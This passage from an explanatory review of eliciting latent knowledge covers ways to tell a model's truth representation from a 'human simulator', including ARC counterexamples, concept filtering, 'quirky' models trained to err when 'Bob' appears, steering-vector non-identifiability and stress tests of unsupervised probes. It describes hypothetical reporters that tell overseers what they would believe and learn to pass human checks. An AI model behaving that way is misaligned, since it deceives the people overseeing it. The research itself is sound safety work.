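People can extend the set of questions they can check. For instance, someone could tamper with the camera and then label the resulting case, which another person watching the video would get wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred possible software flaws, where the person tampering with it exploits flaw 9 and the observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90. These labels rule out a reporter that simulates the observer, but not one that simulates a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. Such a reporter would still miss an attack based on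 physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but then a reporter could simulate the better-informed person instead.

### Penalties on the human simulator

Another option is to change how training chooses between reporters with equal losses. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that should be larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator, and look for a way each penalty could fail.

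| What training penalises | Why this might exclude the simulator | How the simulator could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translating a very large predictor could be more complex still |
| Computation | It has to reason about the whole video to answer any question | The cost of human-like reasoning needn't grow with the predictor, but the cost of translation may |
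| Using variables that the predictor computes late | It needs the finished video | The predictor may determine what people will believe before it determines what happens |
| Inconsistent answers to similar cases | It reports tampering only when people could notice it | It could learn to pass whatever checks people apply |

The counterexample to the penalty on late variables is a thief who first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is compromised, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter penalized for relying on late variables can do well in training by answering "safe" at that point.

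Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false set of answers always passes the consistency checks, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. The Alignment Research Center describes a similar problem with rewarding reporters for more varied answers in *ELK prize results*. A reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many possible worlds that fit the video, so its answers vary without being any more accurate.

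The failures in these counterexamples are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they rejected any proposal with a single plausible counterexample. A penalty that fails in the worst case might still work on a particular model.

With linear probes, though, most of these penalties make little difference. A probe for truth and a probe for human belief are each a single weight vector, so they are equally complex and take equally long to compute. A preference for early layers might separate them if the model represents that a claim is false before it computes what people would say about it, but nothing guarantees that order.

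### Filtering data by concept

Different datasets can separate truth from human belief if the relation between the two changes from one dataset to another. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) study how many such datasets, or environments, are needed to recover chosen concepts. They assume each observation is $x = f(z)$, where $z$ is a latent vector and the mixing function $f$ is injective but can be highly nonlinear. A simple concept is a direction $a$ in the latent space, and its value for an observation is $a \cdot z$.

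The researcher has a base dataset with latent density $p(z)$ and further datasets filtered by concept. To select observations whose concept value is near $b$, someone measures $a \cdot z + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise that doesn't depend on $z$, and keeps those that measure $b$. If $q$ is the density of the noise, which is symmetric around zero, the filtered dataset has the density

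$$p_C(z) \propto p(z)\, q(b - a \cdot z).$$

A simple case shows why filtering helps. Let the noise be normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and filter two datasets on the same concept, one at the value $b$ and the other at $b'$. The base density cancels from the log ratio that a classifier learns when it tells the two datasets apart, which leaves

$$\frac{(a\cdot z - b')^2 - (a\cdot z - b)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const} = \frac{b - b'}{\sigma^2}\, a\cdot z + \text{const}.$$

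The classifier's score is therefore the value of the concept, up to scale and shift, however complicated $f$ is.

This argument uses two filtered datasets for every concept. Rajendran and colleagues also allow filtering on several concepts at once. They prove that, under mild assumptions, $n + 2$ environments are enough to recover $n$ concepts up to order, scale and shift, so truth and human belief would require only four. Most earlier guarantees required at least as many environments as the latent space has dimensions, which for a language model could be thousands.

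Filtering is the hard part because the theorem requires measurement errors that don't depend on $z$, so they can't depend on what the statement is about or on what people believe. If fact-checkers select the statements they consider true, their errors will follow any misconceptions people share, so they are filtering by human belief. The direction $a$ in the formula is then the one for human belief, and the theorem guarantees that the method recovers human belief, even if the dataset is called "true statements".

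Like the other theorems about continuous factors, this one requires truth to be a matter of degree. Rajendran and colleagues assume that language models represent truth linearly, citing earlier experiments. They use their theory to explain why adding a vector to a model's activations can make its answers more truthful, and they report better results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with matrices instead of vectors. This work applies the assumption but does not test whether truth can be identified without labels.

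### When opinion and truth come apart

A method can also use differences in how reliable people are, if it can compare their judgments with a fixed consequence of truth. Suppose a model assesses whether bridge designs are safe, and there are records of which bridges survived a storm. Half of the designs are safe. Safe bridges survive 95 percent of the time and unsafe ones 50 percent. People judge 90 percent of familiar designs correctly but only 60 percent of new ones, and they are wrong equally often about safe and unsafe designs.

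Among the bridges that a safety probe classifies as "safe", 95 percent survive in each group. Among those that a human-opinion probe classifies as "safe", about 90 percent of the familiar designs survive, compared with 77 percent of the new ones. Requiring the relation between a probe's output and survival to be the same in both groups would therefore exclude the opinion probe, without anyone having to label any design as safe.

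This method only works if people's reliability differs between the groups and the effect of safety doesn't. It would also accept a probe that predicted survival, since its relation to the records is perfect and stable. In the vault, it would accept a probe that predicted what the camera will show for the same reason. Many claims about history or mathematics also have no recorded consequences apart from what people have written about them.

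To separate a model's answers from the truth, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2024), fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They trained probes in contexts where the models answered correctly and tested them in contexts containing "Bob". The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, recovered 89 percent of the difference in ranking accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than the training questions.

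These probes kept tracking the right answer when the model's output changed, which a probe for the output could not have done. But the researchers had trained the models to give the right answer in one context and an artificial wrong one in the other, with a name marking the context. Ordinary training text doesn't mark misconceptions this way. If everyone gets a question wrong, the model may never have had to produce the right answer in any context.

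### Many steering vectors with the same effect

Researchers can intervene on the model instead of collecting more data. In activation steering, they add a vector $v$ to the activations at one layer and observe how the output changes. They often take $v$ to be the difference between average activations on two kinds of prompt, such as requests for accurate details and requests for invented ones. Even if adding $v$ makes the answers more truthful, that doesn't establish that $v$ represents truth.

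Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this doesn't follow, because many other vectors have the same effect. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, the change in the output scores is approximately linear:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, so $v$ and $v + v_0$ change the output equally. More prompts don't help if $v_0$ has no effect on any of them. This extends to steering the earlier point that training leaves some directions free.

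The proof covers only the linear approximation, and it needs a suitable $v_0$ to exist. A model has far more possible tokens than activation coordinates, so $J$ could in principle respond to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice it responds to few. As evidence, they report that activations over 200 prompts vary along only 59 of 4,096 directions in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But if each prompt supplies one activation vector, 200 prompts can't show variation along more than 199 directions. Also, pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary can still have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the directions they count as inactive are the ones $J$ doesn't respond to.

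They also steered Llama and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct toward five traits, including truthfulness and politeness, and had other models score the outputs. Adding a random vector perpendicular to $v$ made little difference to the scores. The average effect was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. For truthfulness, the effect was about 0.09 in both models.

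Steering Qwen toward truthfulness moved its next-token scores by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 118. For Llama, the distances were 206 and 121. So the two interventions affected the output differently, even if the trait scores were similar.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length changed the scores more than adding a perpendicular one did. Geometry explains much of this. Replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activations $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as adding one, so even if every direction mattered equally, we would expect adding to change the scores about 0.71 times as much as replacing. The measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and lower for Llama, at 0.47 to 0.68.

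In another test, the effect of a perpendicular vector on truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy trait scores, but noise usually lowers such a measure, because it increases the standard deviation that the effect is divided by. So the tests show that quite different vectors can produce similar trait scores, which is a weaker result than the exact equivalence in the theorem.

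They suggest additional constraints that could narrow down the choice of vector, but they haven't tested whether these recover the right one:

- **Independence** between latent factors would exclude mixtures of them, but truth and human belief are strongly correlated.
- **Sparsity** favours vectors with few active components, and a vector for human belief could be as sparse as one for truth.
- **Several environments** would show which part of a vector stays the same as the subject changes. Human belief would stay too, unless its relation to truth changed.
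- **Consistency across layers** is meant to expose components with no effect, on the grounds that a component that is invisible from one layer should become visible from a later one. In the linear approximation this can't happen. If a change at layer 8 has no effect on the output, neither does the change that it causes at layer 12.

Even a unique steering vector could mean either "this is true" or "people would say this is true". An intervention, like Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use, can show that a model relies on a feature, but it can't distinguish these two meanings because both predict the same change in the model's answers to ordinary questions.

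### Stress tests on weaker rivals

No experiment can directly test a rival that agrees with truth on every question people can check. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that existing methods also struggle with easier rivals. They built datasets that lack convenient properties of the usual benchmarks and tested methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

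| Challenge | Data | Model size | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more salient feature | Maths solutions with a professor's opinion, unusual punctuation or a different tense | 8B | Truth is the strongest contrast in the data |
| A competing label | Political statements from a fact-checking site, and comments from a news site | 8B | The prompt determines which feature stands out |
| Imbalanced training data | Maths solutions, and sequences of computer commands | 8B for maths, both for commands | True and false claims are both common |
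| Impossible questions | Maths solutions mixed with political opinions | 70B | Every claim is either true or false |

The unsupervised methods included CCS, the top principal component, and a prompting method that repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples. An easy-to-hard probe was trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. For comparison, Canavan and colleagues also used random probes and methods that were given the correct labels for the task. The unsupervised probes also got some help from labels, because the researchers chose the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems and decided which end of each probe meant "true" by which choice scored higher.

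**Salient features.** For each maths problem, the model judged which of two solutions was correct. When the prompt included a professor's preference for one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. These results extend the earlier experiments with Alice's opinions to more methods, including some that use labels from an easier task.

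The professor's opinion is a form of human belief, but it is much easier to distinguish from truth than the human simulator is. It matches the truth only half the time, so five randomly chosen labels from the same task would rule it out with about 97 percent probability. The easy-to-hard probe had labels, but none from problems where a professor was wrong.

For the political statements, one prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing and another was about whether it was factually correct. With the correctness prompt, almost every method still agreed more with the labels for political leaning than with those for correctness. Only combinations of many principal components did better. Similarly, with a prompt about whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except repeated prompting matched the toxicity labels about as closely as the labels for explicitness, or more closely.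 The political result may be partly because a model with 8 billion parameters may not know whether a politician's claim is correct, in which case it has no belief for a method to elicit.

**Imbalanced data.** CCS and the principal component method both subtract the average activation for each answer. If every claim in the training set has the same truth value, this should also remove the truth feature. If 99 percent of the claims have the same truth value, a two-valued truth feature has only about 4 percent of the variance it would have in a balanced set, so other features can easily dominate.

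The results only partly fit this prediction. Both methods did much worse when the training set contained only correct maths solutions, as expected. But with only incorrect solutions, they did at least as well as with a balanced set, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. One possible explanation is that some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, so the model's confidence still varies after the subtraction. If so, the assumption that the truth feature takes exactly two values was wrong, and the extra variation helped the methods.

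In the other imbalanced task, probes had to distinguish safe sequences of ten commands from ones that downloaded and ran malware. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75 percent of the time. Although it was trained only on comparisons of numbers, the easy-to-hard probe did so 87 percent of the time on the larger model and 67 percent on the smaller one.

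The 87 percent is encouraging because it suggests that something the probe learned from arithmetic carries over to a very different task. But a weaker model had written at least one command in 58 percent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could have gained some accuracy by detecting that model's commands.

**Impossible questions.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with opinions such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and intermediate ones to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measure this as the share of the total variance that comes from differences among the maths scores:

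$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

where $G$ stands for the maths scores, $P$ for the political ones, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their means. The share is 50 percent if both have the same distribution and approaches 100 percent if all the opinions get the average maths score.

Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80 percent of the time, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a share of 60 percent. Repeated prompting gave confident scores to opinions, and CCS mostly separated the maths from the politics. The confidence term in the CCS loss leaves no way to represent "neither". The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that its two halves differ so much that texts were easy to sort by origin.

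**Combined methods.** Canavan and colleagues also tried two ways to make the methods more robust. The first trains a probe on both the CCS loss for the hard task and labels from the easy task, in the hope that the labels will exclude features CCS would otherwise find. The second adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which are either random or principal components. It either weights each probe by its performance on the easy task or gives it a positive or negative sign depending on whether it agrees with the majority so far.

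These combinations sometimes helped, as on the political statements, but none was reliable across the datasets. Voting has the same weakness as any set of views with shared errors, because probes on the same activations can all track the professor's opinion. Normalising within clusters had helped against random words but did not help appreciably against the professor's opinion. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or more sophisticated consistency requirements, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so newer models and methods might do better.
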